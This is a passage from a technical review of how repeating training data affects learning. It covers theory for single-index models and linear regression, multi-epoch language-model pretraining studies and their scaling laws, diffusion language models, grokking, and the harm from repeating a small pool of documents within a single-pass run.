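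Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results in *Repetita Iuvant* by training on one example at a time and using each twice in a row. They expect, but did not prove, the same effect when the second use comes an epoch later, because updates on other examples should barely change the neuron's weights along x.

Weak recovery alone does not guarantee good predictions. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that a two-layer network trained with reuse also reaches low test error, and needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, for any polynomial link. Moniri and Hassani (2026) found in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* that the advantage persists when the number of neurons grows in proportion to d.

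### Targets that stay hard

Reusing data helps by transforming the labels, so the best transformation limits how much it can help. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent achievable by applying a function to the labels. It is at most 2 for every polynomial link function.

An even link, such as He₄, gives x and −x the same label. Every function of the label then has the same symmetry, so none of them correlates with ⟨x, θ⟩ and the exponent cannot fall to 1. Dandi and colleagues proved that no fixed number of steps on a batch proportional to d is enough for such targets. Reuse still helps if training continues for longer, because squaring the labels lowers the exponent of He₄ from 4 to 2. The simulations of Arnaboldi and colleagues illustrate four cases:

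| Link | Information exponent | Examples needed, each used once | Examples needed, each used twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (z if positive, otherwise 0) | 1 | d | d |
| He₂ | 2 | d log d | d log d |
| He₃ | 3 | d² | d |
| He₄ | 4 | d³ | d log d |

(Their theorem has one more factor of log d in the two even cases.)

Labels with only two values are harder still. Suppose the label y is the sign of z₁z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the input's components along three hidden directions. Then y is +1 or −1, so y² is always 1, y³ equals y, and transforming the label adds nothing. Arnaboldi and colleagues showed that this target stays hard with reuse. If the label is the product z₁z₂z₃ itself, reuse lowers the requirement from about d² examples to about d log d. The sign target becomes learnable if an easier term such as He₂(z₁) is added to it, because the network can find the first direction and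 use it to find the other two.

### Step size, and other routes to the same gain

The stored label matters only if the first update is large enough. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, calculated how the number of examples needed depends on the first step size. Reuse has its full benefit at a step size of about 1/d. With a much smaller step, the neuron needs as many examples as in one-pass training, even though it still trains on each one twice.

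They also got the gain with a single-pass method. For each example, it first updates the neuron's output weight and then uses the new weight to update w. The new weight contains y, so the update of w contains y². For He₃, this lowers the number of examples needed from about d² to about d, as long as the step size for the output weight stays constant as d grows. There is no gain if the step size is 1/√d or smaller.

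The neuron therefore needs an update that depends nonlinearly on the label. Repeating the data can produce one, and so can changing the loss function. Similarly, in the sparse parity experiments, better initial weights could replace repetition.

### Full-batch training on an even target

Transforming the labels cannot bring the exponent of an even link below 2, so it gives no advantage on a target whose exponent is already 2. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, proved that reuse can still help there in a different way. Their link is a truncated square,

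g(z) = min(z², M)

with M a large constant, and the neuron uses the same function. One-pass training needs on the order of d log d examples. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every update, needs only on the order of d, and no method can do better than that except by a constant factor. With squared error and very small initial weights, it also recovers θ exactly. After about log d updates, each of which is one epoch, the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per update.

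With the plain square z² and the simplified loss, full-batch training has no such advantage. Training then amounts to multiplying w again and again by the matrix

A = (2/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ

where n is the number of examples. The vector w turns toward the direction that A stretches most. On average, A stretches θ by a factor of 6 and every other direction by 2. But the largest of the n labels is about 2 ln n, and that one example stretches its own direction by about 4d ln(n)/n. Until n is on the order of d log d, this can exceed 6, and the neuron turns toward outliers instead of θ. Truncation removes the outliers.

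The separation is small compared with the one for He₃, since log d is about 9 at d = 10,000. The lower bound for one-pass training assumes a step size of at most about 1/d, so Kovačević and colleagues do not rule out every one-pass method.

### The value of another epoch in linear regression

Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, studied linear regression with random noise in the labels. They asked how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass over it to match K epochs on N examples. They call this factor the effective reuse rate:

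E(K, N) = N′/N

Here N′ is the smallest number of fresh examples a single pass needs to reach an expected loss no higher than that of the multi-epoch run. If E is 4 after five epochs, those five epochs are equivalent to one pass over a dataset four times as large.

Their main theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded and vary at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that the number of epochs grows no faster than N^0.1. The learning rate is constant within a run but has the best value for each K and N. Then

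E ≈ K, if K is much smaller than log N

E ≈ (λ_mean / 4λ_min) log N, if K is much larger than log N

where λ_mean and λ_min are the average and smallest variance of the inputs over all directions. At first, an extra epoch is worth as much as the same number of new examples. Later it is worth almost nothing.

To see why the limit grows with N, consider the error above the unavoidable minimum. For repeated data it is roughly

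a exp(−2λ_min ηKN) + bη + σ²d/(2N)

where η is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the noise, d is the number of inputs, and a and b are constants. The first term is what remains of the initial error after KN updates. The second arises because a constant learning rate keeps the weights fluctuating. The third comes from the noise in the N recorded labels, and more epochs cannot remove it.

More updates, on old or new examples, allow a smaller learning rate without leaving too much of the initial error. The first two terms therefore fall together, roughly as log(KN)/(KN). After one pass they are still larger than σ²d/(2N) by a factor on the order of log N, so about log N epochs are useful before the label noise dominates. A larger dataset has a lower noise floor, but a single pass ends at a larger multiple of it.

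If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the factor in front of log N is 1/4. Based on this leading term, repeating the data endlessly makes a million examples worth about 3.5 million and a billion worth about 5.2 billion.

However, the logarithm depends on the constant learning rate. Yan and colleagues point out that with a suitably decaying learning rate, a single pass comes within a constant factor of the noise floor. The value of repetition then has an upper limit that does not grow with N. Since language-model developers normally lower the learning rate during training, this version of the theorem only weakly supports repeating larger corpora more often.

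Their second model gives another reason. Each example contains one feature, labels have no noise, and feature i appears with a probability proportional to i^−(a−b), much as some words are common and most are rare. Feature i also needs about iᵇ exposures before the learner knows its weight. One pass over N examples teaches roughly the first N^(1/a) features, but the dataset contains about N^(1/(a−b)) of them. Further epochs teach the remaining features until K reaches about

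N^(b/(a−b))

and after that only new data can supply features that the dataset lacks. With a = 4.5 and b = 1, the exponent is 2/7, so a dataset ten times larger supports about 1.9 times as many epochs. Simulations gave an exponent of 0.279, close to the predicted 0.286.

*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) also shows that several passes help when examples are scarce, under power-law assumptions about the inputs and the true weights.

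### Two checks on language models

Yan and colleagues trained a 0.3-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs on each of five datasets, ranging from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. They compared the losses with those from a run on 200 billion fresh tokens, using a constant learning rate for all runs. For about the first five epochs, the effective reuse rate rose almost as fast as the number of epochs. It then leveled off, later for larger datasets.

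As a measure of the turning point, they took the epoch at which E fell to 0.75K. The best fit was

K ≈ 0.80 log N + 5.21

with N in billions of tokens, or about five epochs for a billion tokens. The increase is slight: a dataset ten times larger adds fewer than two epochs. Five dataset sizes also cannot establish that the relationship is logarithmic, but the direction agrees with the theory.

Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained a model with 85 million parameters on 10 to 100 million tokens without weight decay. The epoch with the lowest held-out loss came earlier for larger datasets, falling from about 14 to 9. This is compatible with Yan and colleagues' finding that repetition keeps nearly its full value for longer on larger datasets. Yan and colleagues measured when old text becomes clearly less valuable than new text, whereas the lowest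 loss marks the point after which more training on old text does harm.

The regression theorem cannot describe that harm, because it assumes the best learning rate for each number of epochs. Yang and colleagues therefore analyzed a random-feature model, which passes its inputs through a fixed random transformation and trains only the weights that follow. When the model has exactly as many trainable weights as training examples, and the labels have no noise, its expected test loss eventually rises with the square root of training time. The part of the loss that rises depends on the random features, so averaging the predictions of several models reduces it. Averaging also reduced the late rise in their language models, but they consider the agreement only qualitative, because a language model learns its features instead of keeping them fixed.

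### Small experiments that the theorems do not cover

The hidden-direction theorems support the small experiments' finding that repetition can make a target learnable when the same number of updates on fresh data would fail, but they do not explain the arithmetic results. Liu, Goel and colleagues note that transforming labels gives no provable advantage on discrete problems such as sparse parity and modular addition, yet they found a speedup on these problems. The theorems also compare reuse with no reuse, whereas their full-batch runs repeated the small and large datasets equally often.

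Chance imbalances in the small set do not appear to fully explain the speedup. A small random set may contain slightly more +1s than −1s at some positions, which can help a network find the relevant inputs. But the speedup remained with a balanced small set, and giving fresh data the same imbalances did not close the gap.

Their theorem describes how accidental patterns make one layer grow faster when the labels are the product of two inputs. Training that starts on N examples, with N between d and d², takes about (Nd)^(1/4) updates, up to logarithmic factors. Training on all the data takes about √m updates, where m is the width of the network. The predicted advantage therefore grows with width, but in their experiments it was largest in narrow networks. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but does not predict the size of the effect in a real network.

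Linear regression cannot reproduce the arithmetic results either. In linear regression, repetition reduces the number of distinct examples needed but not the number of updates. Liu, Goel and colleagues suspect that repetition reduces the number of updates only in models whose loss has a more complicated shape.

Theory is further from explaining delayed generalization, or grokking. The hidden-direction proofs cover two updates per example, or about log d epochs in the full-batch case, whereas grokking can take thousands of epochs. The proof that linear classifiers can generalize late covers training long after the model fits the training data, but those models learn no features. The random-feature theory also covers late training, but in its central case the test loss gets worse.

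The assumption of independent examples limits the one-pass results as well. Dandi and colleagues note that real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass may come close to updating twice on the same example. They argue that theories of reuse may describe such training better than theories of perfectly fresh data.

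## Repeating a whole language-model corpus

In linear regression, the first few epochs help almost as much as new data, and later ones add little. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models by training them repeatedly on the whole of a fixed corpus. The first epochs help nearly as much as new text, but with enough repetition, held-out loss usually starts to rise. How soon this happens depends on model size, the amount of text and the regularization.

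### Four passes over the same text

For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The models had 10 million to 9 billion parameters and were trained for up to 1,500 epochs. Each run had its own learning-rate schedule and continued to its planned end even if held-out loss had begun to rise.

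In the best-known comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained either once on 178 billion tokens or four times on 44 billion. Repetition raised the final held-out loss by only 0.5 percent. This result is the source of the common rule that text can be used about four times with almost no harm to performance. In runs with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training.

To predict the effect of other epoch counts, the researchers adapted the scaling law from the Chinchilla work, which estimates loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

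L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. For repeated text, they replaced D with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U r (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/r))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs and r is a constant that they estimated at 15.4. They discounted excess parameters in a similar way. By this formula, four epochs are worth 3.7 passes over new text, 16 epochs are worth 10.6, and endless repetition is worth 16.4.

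The formula assumes that additional epochs never raise the loss. Muennighoff and colleagues did see loss rise in some runs, but they left most of those out of the fit. They argued that better regularization would probably prevent the rise, and that a developer could stop training earlier anyway. The formula therefore describes how the benefit of repetition fades, but not when repetition becomes harmful.

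A small rise in validation loss is not always a sign of harm, though. The developers of Galactica, a model for scientific text, stopped training after 4.25 epochs because validation loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar increases at the start of new epochs in their largest models, but the loss soon began falling again.

### Strong weight decay

Kim and colleagues studied harmful levels of repetition by training models on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on computing power. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, the held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell and then rose as they added epochs, while training loss kept falling. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters ended with a higher held-out loss than one with 600 million.

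They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together for each size:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. The results closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters and loss in nats per token. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms.) The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the customary value, which brings it into the range of the modular-arithmetic experiments, where the usual value was 1.

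Weight decay makes old updates fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps, which suggests why such a high value helps. In these runs, an epoch takes about 760 updates. For the largest model, at its peak learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 gives 10,000 updates, which is longer than the whole eight-epoch run. A weight decay of 3.2 gives about 310, or less than half an epoch. Most of what the model learns from a passage has therefore faded by the time the passage comes round again, unless other text has taught it the same thing. That should favor general patterns over the details of individual passages. (The fading slows down late in the run, when the learning rate falls.)

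### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, which average the outputs of several models that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data. Two 300-million-parameter models can do better together than one model with 600 million. The researchers estimated the limit of each method by extrapolating its results:

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Loss in nats per token |
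|---|---|
| Customary weight decay, best run | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Models in an ensemble generally worked best with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as a model used alone. Each model then overfits more, but differently from the others, so averaging cancels part of the error. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that averaging reduces the late rise in loss.

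The last limit matches standard training on 5.17 times as much text. That figure depends on several layers of curve fitting, and the measured gains are smaller. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text, and the best single model matched 2.09 times as much. The final model can still be small. A new 300-million-parameter model, trained on the original text plus text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

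### The value and the cost of a repeated token

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, point out that researchers have judged repetition against two baselines. The first is a single epoch on the same text, which shows whether it is worth continuing to train when there is no more text. The second is a single epoch on new text with the same total number of tokens as the repeated run, which shows how much is lost by not having that new text. A run can look good against the first baseline and bad against the second.

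For the first comparison, they find the amount of new text, U_eq, that would give the same loss in one epoch. The average value of a repeated token is then

v = (U_eq − U)/(RU − U)

A v of 1 means repeated text is as good as new text, and 0 means it adds nothing. For example, a model with about 59 million parameters, trained twice on 25 billion tokens, did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion new ones. The second epoch added the equivalent of 21.2 billion new tokens, so v is 0.85. This estimate is imprecise because loss hardly changes with more data at this point. A change of 0.002 in the measured loss could put v anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

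Their main experiment consisted of 175 runs on web text, using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new text. Over eight epochs, the average value was about 0.65 in the runs with 300 tokens per parameter. With 5 tokens per parameter, it was zero or negative, so training for eight epochs was no better than training for one on the same text.

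For the second comparison, the extra loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ΔL = 0.0203 z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) N_total/U

N_total is the number of parameters, including those that store the vocabulary. Loss is measured in bits per byte of text and is typically around 1.0 to 1.2 for single-epoch models of this kind. z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, so repetition does more harm when the model is large relative to its text.

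Take a model with 400 million parameters and a billion unique tokens, so that N_total/U is 0.4:

- With 4 epochs, z = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and the extra loss is about 0.025 bits per byte.
- With 16 epochs, z = 15 × 0.4 = 6, and the extra loss is about 0.14 bits per byte.

The baseline is 4 billion new tokens in the first case and 16 billion in the second, so the larger gap doesn't by itself mean that the model got worse between epochs 4 and 16.

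The earlier formula treats repeated text as a reduced amount of new text, which implies that a model can never end up worse than after its first epoch. But this happened in 21 of the 80 multi-epoch runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single-epoch run on the same amount of text. Adding a penalty based on z to the ordinary scaling law reduced the typical error of the fit from 13 to 3 percent.

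### The critical epoch count

Chai and Xiong define the critical epoch count as the number of epochs at which v falls to one half. It hardly depended on model size and was roughly

R_c ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter, repeats included. The measured values were 4 to 5.3 epochs up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10 to 11.8 at 300. With longer training, new text would also have brought less improvement, so repeated text compares better with it.

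This is much less tolerance for repetition than in the earlier formula, where the average value of repeated tokens falls to one half only after about 25 epochs. The training method probably accounts for part of the difference. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout, and they cite other work showing that weight decay makes repetition less harmful. They also found that with 32 epochs, a model trained with AdamW had a lower loss than one trained with the newer optimizer Muon, although Muon was better with a single epoch.

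The best number of epochs varies even more between studies. On 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss from a 146-million-parameter model after 59 epochs. For the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a formula that Chai and Xiong fitted to their own loss minima predicts that about four epochs would be best. Such formulas are useful for comparing runs with the same training recipe, but they don't give a universal limit on repetition.

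Strong weight decay also changes how far scaling up helps. With 500 million unique tokens and no weight decay, Chai and Xiong's fit gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range of the fit, using more compute for either size or epochs makes the model worse. With strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues' models kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters on less than half as much text. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, z would be 49 after eight epochs, and the cost law would predict an extra loss of 1.3 bits per byte. That is about as much as the model's entire loss, so the law doesn't extend to such runs.

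### Why studies disagree about larger models

Some researchers have concluded that larger models tolerate less repetition, while others have found that size has little effect. They disagree mostly because they kept different things fixed when they changed model size.

If the corpus stays the same, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so z rises. Chai and Xiong trained eight sizes on the same billion tokens of web text. The table gives the change in held-out loss for three of them, in bits per byte, compared with a single epoch of the same model:

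| Parameters | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs | 16 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million | −0.041 | −0.068 | −0.083 | −0.090 | −0.094 |
| 252 million | −0.048 | −0.077 | −0.085 | −0.076 | −0.056 |
| 2 billion | −0.065 | −0.090 | −0.045 | +0.120 | +0.496 |

A second epoch helped the largest model the most, but a 32nd epoch also hurt it the most. The estimated best number of epochs fell from 15.3 for a model with 127 million parameters to 3.6 for the one with 2 billion. The three smallest models showed no clear rise even after 64 epochs.

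The pattern nearly disappears if the corpus grows with the model. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On computer code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5. With tuned weight decay, Kim and colleagues also found that the best number of epochs was stable for a fixed ratio of parameters to unique tokens, but higher, at about 16. When total training tokens per parameter stay fixed, repetition can even hurt larger models slightly less than smaller ones, as Chai and Xiong found in runs that repeated only part of the text.

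This explains how earlier results can all be right. Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models degrade more, but they kept the corpus fixed, so larger models had less text per parameter. The four-epoch comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives a z of about 0.6 and a predicted increase in loss of only about 0.01 bits per byte. Yan and colleagues found that larger datasets tolerate more epochs, which also fits because more text for the same model lowers z.

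Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens are worth more when there are more training tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues (2026) had concluded the opposite. Qin and colleagues inferred the value from a formula fitted to all their runs. Chai and Xiong read it from measured single-epoch losses, which is more reliable where the loss curve is nearly flat. But Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay, so the disagreement may partly reflect different training methods.

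### Choosing a repeat count from small models

The best count changes with model size, so a developer can't simply copy it from a small trial model. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) measured how much harm copying it does. In their runs, a specialized corpus of 100 million tokens made up 80 percent of the training text, and the rest was general web text. They compared 4 to 48 passes over the specialized corpus. More passes also meant longer training and more web text, so they did not vary repetition alone.

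On a corpus of mathematical text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a lower loss than 16, by about 0.5 nats per token in each of two independent experiments. On court decisions, training a 520-million-parameter model for the number of passes that was best at 80 million parameters gave a loss 2.49 nats per token higher than the best number tested for the larger model. This means the larger model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 12 times lower.

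To address this, they train models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters with every pass count and measure how far each count falls behind the best one. They extrapolate these gaps to the larger size and keep the three most promising counts. On medical papers and court decisions, these three always included the best of the seven counts they originally tested, at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. Predicting a single best count was less reliable. On the mathematical corpus, a simple formula picked 4 passes for the largest model, but 8 were better.

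### Spacing and altering the repeats

At the same epoch count, the order of the text can matter a great deal. When Chai and Xiong repeated each section of a corpus several times in a row before moving on, held-out loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they went through the whole corpus before repeating any of it. Shuffling the sections within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte. A small difference in loss between training text and unseen text doesn't prove that a model generalizes well, because repeating sections in a row almost removed this difference even though the model had learned less in general and predicted new text less well.

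The harm from repetition also depends on the kind of text. A 59-million-parameter model trained for 16 epochs on 200 million tokens of code ended 0.16 bits per byte above its best loss. When the model was trained on books instead, its loss did not rise. Code is already more repetitive than books, and across seven kinds of text, repeating the data did more harm when the text was more predictable.

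Another approach is to alter the text each time it is repeated. Random-token replacement swaps some of the input tokens for random ones, but the model must still predict the original next token. Shin and Kim (2026) tested this in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, replacing 15 percent of the input tokens in ten small corpora of 2.3 to 7.4 million tokens. Their main model had 336 million parameters and trained for about 22 epochs on the larger corpora. Without token replacement, it always reached its lowest held-out loss within the first eight epochs.

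On Korean web text, replacement lowered the final loss by 0.93 nats per token and removed about a third of the rise in loss after the minimum. It lowered the minimum itself by only 0.06 nats per token, which is within the variation between runs. Replacement therefore mostly helps runs that continue well past the minimum.

The reason is that a model can't fully trust an input that may be wrong. Suppose that each token depends only on the one before it. If the model sees a token that has a probability a of being genuine, its best prediction is

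a × (prediction from that token) + (1 − a) × (average frequencies in the corpus)

If a is 0.85, and a word follows with probability 0.9 but makes up only 1 percent of the corpus, the model should give it a probability of about 0.77. This caution does some harm from the start, but it helps once the model is overconfident about text it has memorized. On highly predictable text, the harm can outweigh the benefit. Replacement raised the final loss on only one of the ten corpora, a set of very repetitive census records.

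On an artificial source, models trained using replacement reproduced more 50-token passages word for word than models trained without it, even though their held-out loss rose less. Verbatim memorization and the rise in held-out loss are therefore partly separate effects.

Chai and Xiong altered the text more gently, by dividing the same words into different tokens on each pass. This raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte with 4 epochs but lowered it by 0.154 with 16. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that combining weight decay with masking, which hides some input tokens, also helps a model make better use of limited text.

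### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the words on both sides, rather than to predict words from left to right. The hidden tokens change from one epoch to the next, so each repeat of a passage gives the model a different set of tokens to predict, much as random cropping produces many images from one photograph.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models also overfit eventually, but much later. From more than 21,000 runs, they estimated that the best number of epochs is proportional to

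U^0.39 / N^0.55

Doubling the unique text therefore raises the best number of epochs by about 31 percent, and doubling the model size lowers it by about 32 percent. For a model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens, the estimate is about 1,100 epochs. No one has tested this. Such a run would process about 1.1 quadrillion tokens, more than 4,000 times the roughly 260 billion in the study's largest single-epoch datasets.

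For a billion parameters and a billion tokens, the same rule gives roughly 260 epochs. The ordinary model of that size in Chai and Xiong's experiments did best after about four. The training methods differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it is too large for small differences in settings to explain. Diffusion models tolerate repetition better, but they need two to five times as much data as ordinary models when both train for a single epoch with the same computing power. Ni and colleagues also found that weight decay made little difference over one epoch but helped over many.

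### The search for a late second improvement

Muennighoff and colleagues briefly describe the result closest to grokking in these experiments. They trained several models on 100 million tokens for different numbers of epochs. In all of them, held-out loss was higher at 200 epochs and then lower again in longer runs, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) found that both held-out loss and test accuracy can follow this pattern in modular division.

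The second fall in loss resembles grokking only to a limited extent. The lowest losses on those 100 million tokens came at around 20 to 60 epochs, so the second fall does not seem to have produced a better model. Each point also came from a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule, so the results do not show one model improving after a long delay.

Kim and colleagues found that within single runs with strong weight decay, loss fell slowly at first and then quickly near the end, finishing lower than in a run with weak weight decay. Unlike in grokking, training loss and held-out loss dropped together, as the learning rate approached zero.

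Most of the runs were also very short by the standards of the small experiments:

| Experiment | Largest number of epochs |
|---|---|
| Wang and Kanamori | 48 |
| Kim and colleagues | 64 |
| Chai and Xiong | 64 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,500 |
| Modular addition (Nanda and colleagues) | 40,000 |
| Modular division (Power and colleagues) | about 110,000 |

In the modular-addition run, test loss began its sudden fall at epoch 9,400, almost 150 times as many epochs as in a 64-epoch language-model run. But 64 epochs on 200 million tokens take about 49,000 updates, more than the whole modular-addition run. Some of the language-model runs may therefore have been long enough if what matters is the number of updates after memorization, but none were if the model has to return to each example thousands of times.

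These language models also learn in a different order from networks trained on the modular tasks, which memorize first and find the rule later. Their held-out loss falls first, as they learn patterns that apply to new text, and then they overfit. A model that has already learned the general patterns may have no better solution left to find. It could still learn a particular rule late without a noticeable change in average loss, but these studies did not test for that.

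None of these studies included a direct test, though one would be feasible. Ten thousand epochs on 100 million tokens come to a trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 900 billion in the longest runs by Muennighoff and colleagues, and a much smaller model would be enough.

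## Repeating a few documents within a single-pass run

A corpus can consist almost entirely of text that appears only once and still contain a few documents that appear hundreds of times. To study such cases, researchers deliberately repeat some documents in an otherwise single-pass run. They measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting other text and how much of the repeated text it retains.

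### A small pool that supplies a tenth of the tokens

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiments, 90 percent of the tokens were fresh and the rest came from a small pool of repeated text. The researchers kept these proportions fixed and varied the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

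Repeating a pool of intermediate size did more harm than repeating a larger pool fewer times or a smaller pool more times. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of 100 million tokens repeated about 100 times, which raised held-out loss nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained on clean data.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half that size about 2.2. Suppose that memorizing the pool brings the loss on it to zero, but makes the larger model as bad at all other text as the smaller one. The average training loss is then

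0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is still below 2.0, so training favors this trade. A large pool with few repeats is too much to memorize, and a tiny pool takes up little of the model's capacity. In between, they suspect, the model can memorize the pool only by using a large part of its capacity. The damage did peak where the loss on the pool approached zero. But the arithmetic shows only that such a trade would pay, not that memorizing the pool has to cost so much.

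Repetition damaged copying far more than prediction in general. The researchers tested models on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book repeated eleven times, which a model can predict well by copying. When 3 percent of the training data was repeated text, at the most damaging number of repeats, some models did no better on this test than clean models (those trained without the repeated text) a third of their size. On ordinary held-out text, their loss matched that of clean models smaller by a factor of at most 1.15. Induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, had also deteriorated.

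When the repeated documents supplied 90 percent of the tokens, held-out loss could fall, rise and fall again within a single run. This is the epoch-wise double descent known from image classifiers. At 50 percent, the loss went through a long plateau instead of rising.

### The worst repeat count at each model size

Because Hernandez and colleagues gave every model the same number of tokens, smaller models trained for longer relative to their size. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, scaled the number of tokens with the model instead. (They give the older study's budget as 300 billion tokens in one place and 100 billion in another. The original experiments used 100 billion.)

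They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on deduplicated educational web pages. The smaller models received 5 to 80 tokens per parameter and the largest received 20. Again, 10 percent of the tokens came from a repeated pool. With T training tokens and R repeats, the pool contains

D = 0.1 T / R

unique tokens. The copies were scattered at random through the fresh text, and the test documents appeared in neither part.

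In every series of runs, held-out loss was highest at an intermediate repeat count. At the worst count, it was 1.0 to 4.2 percent above the loss of a clean run, with a median of 3.1 percent. The location of the peak depended strongly on model size:

| Parameters | Worst repeat count | Pool size at that count | Compute a clean run needs for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens | 81 percent |
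| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens | 67 percent |

Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated the last column by fitting a curve of loss against compute to the clean runs, then reading off how much compute a clean run would need to reach the same loss. The curve is shallow, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the figure would have been around 90 percent. It was 67 percent, so the repeats must also have made the model worse at predicting other text.

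The exact percentages are uncertain because each setting had only one run and the curve has three constants fitted to only six data points. The curve matches the clean runs to within about 0.015 nats, and an error of that size would move the 67 percent figure by about five points. There is stronger evidence that a peak exists, since one appeared at every model size and training length.

The fitted relationship between model size and worst repeat count is

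R ≈ 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96

where N includes the parameters that store the vocabulary. These dominate the smallest model, which has only 4.9 million others, compared with 169 million in the largest. Counting only the others, the worst repeat count falls by a factor of nine while model size grows by a factor of 34, which would give an exponent of roughly 0.6 instead of 0.96. The formula also breaks down for large models. At about 60 billion parameters, it puts the worst repeat count at 1, which means no repetition at all. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it for exact predictions at that scale.

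Chai and Xiong found a related effect at lower repeat counts. When they held the numbers of training tokens and unique tokens fixed, concentrating the repeats on fewer samples raised held-out loss.

### Duplicated rows in linear regression

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression. Each label is a weighted sum of many independent Gaussian inputs, but the learner has access to only m of them. The missing inputs act as noise with variance σ². The training set has n examples that occur once and d that occur r times each.

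Independent noise partly averages out, but r copies of an example all carry the same noise. They therefore contribute r² to the variance, where r different examples would contribute only r. If C₁ is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples that occur once, and C₂ the same sum over the distinct repeated examples, the expected test loss is

σ² [1 + tr(A⁻¹ B A⁻¹)], with A = C₁ + rC₂ and B = C₁ + r²C₂

The trace is the extra loss from fitting noise. Take m = 100 and 10,000 training rows, of which 1,000 come from the repeated pool. The formula then gives roughly these values:

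| Copies of each repeated example | Distinct repeated examples | Extra loss, as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 11 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02 |

A single example can distort the learner's predictions along only one direction. More copies make the learner fit the noise in that example more closely, but once it fits the example almost exactly, further copies change very little. Since the repeated share is fixed, more copies of each example mean fewer distinct repeated examples, so fewer directions are distorted.

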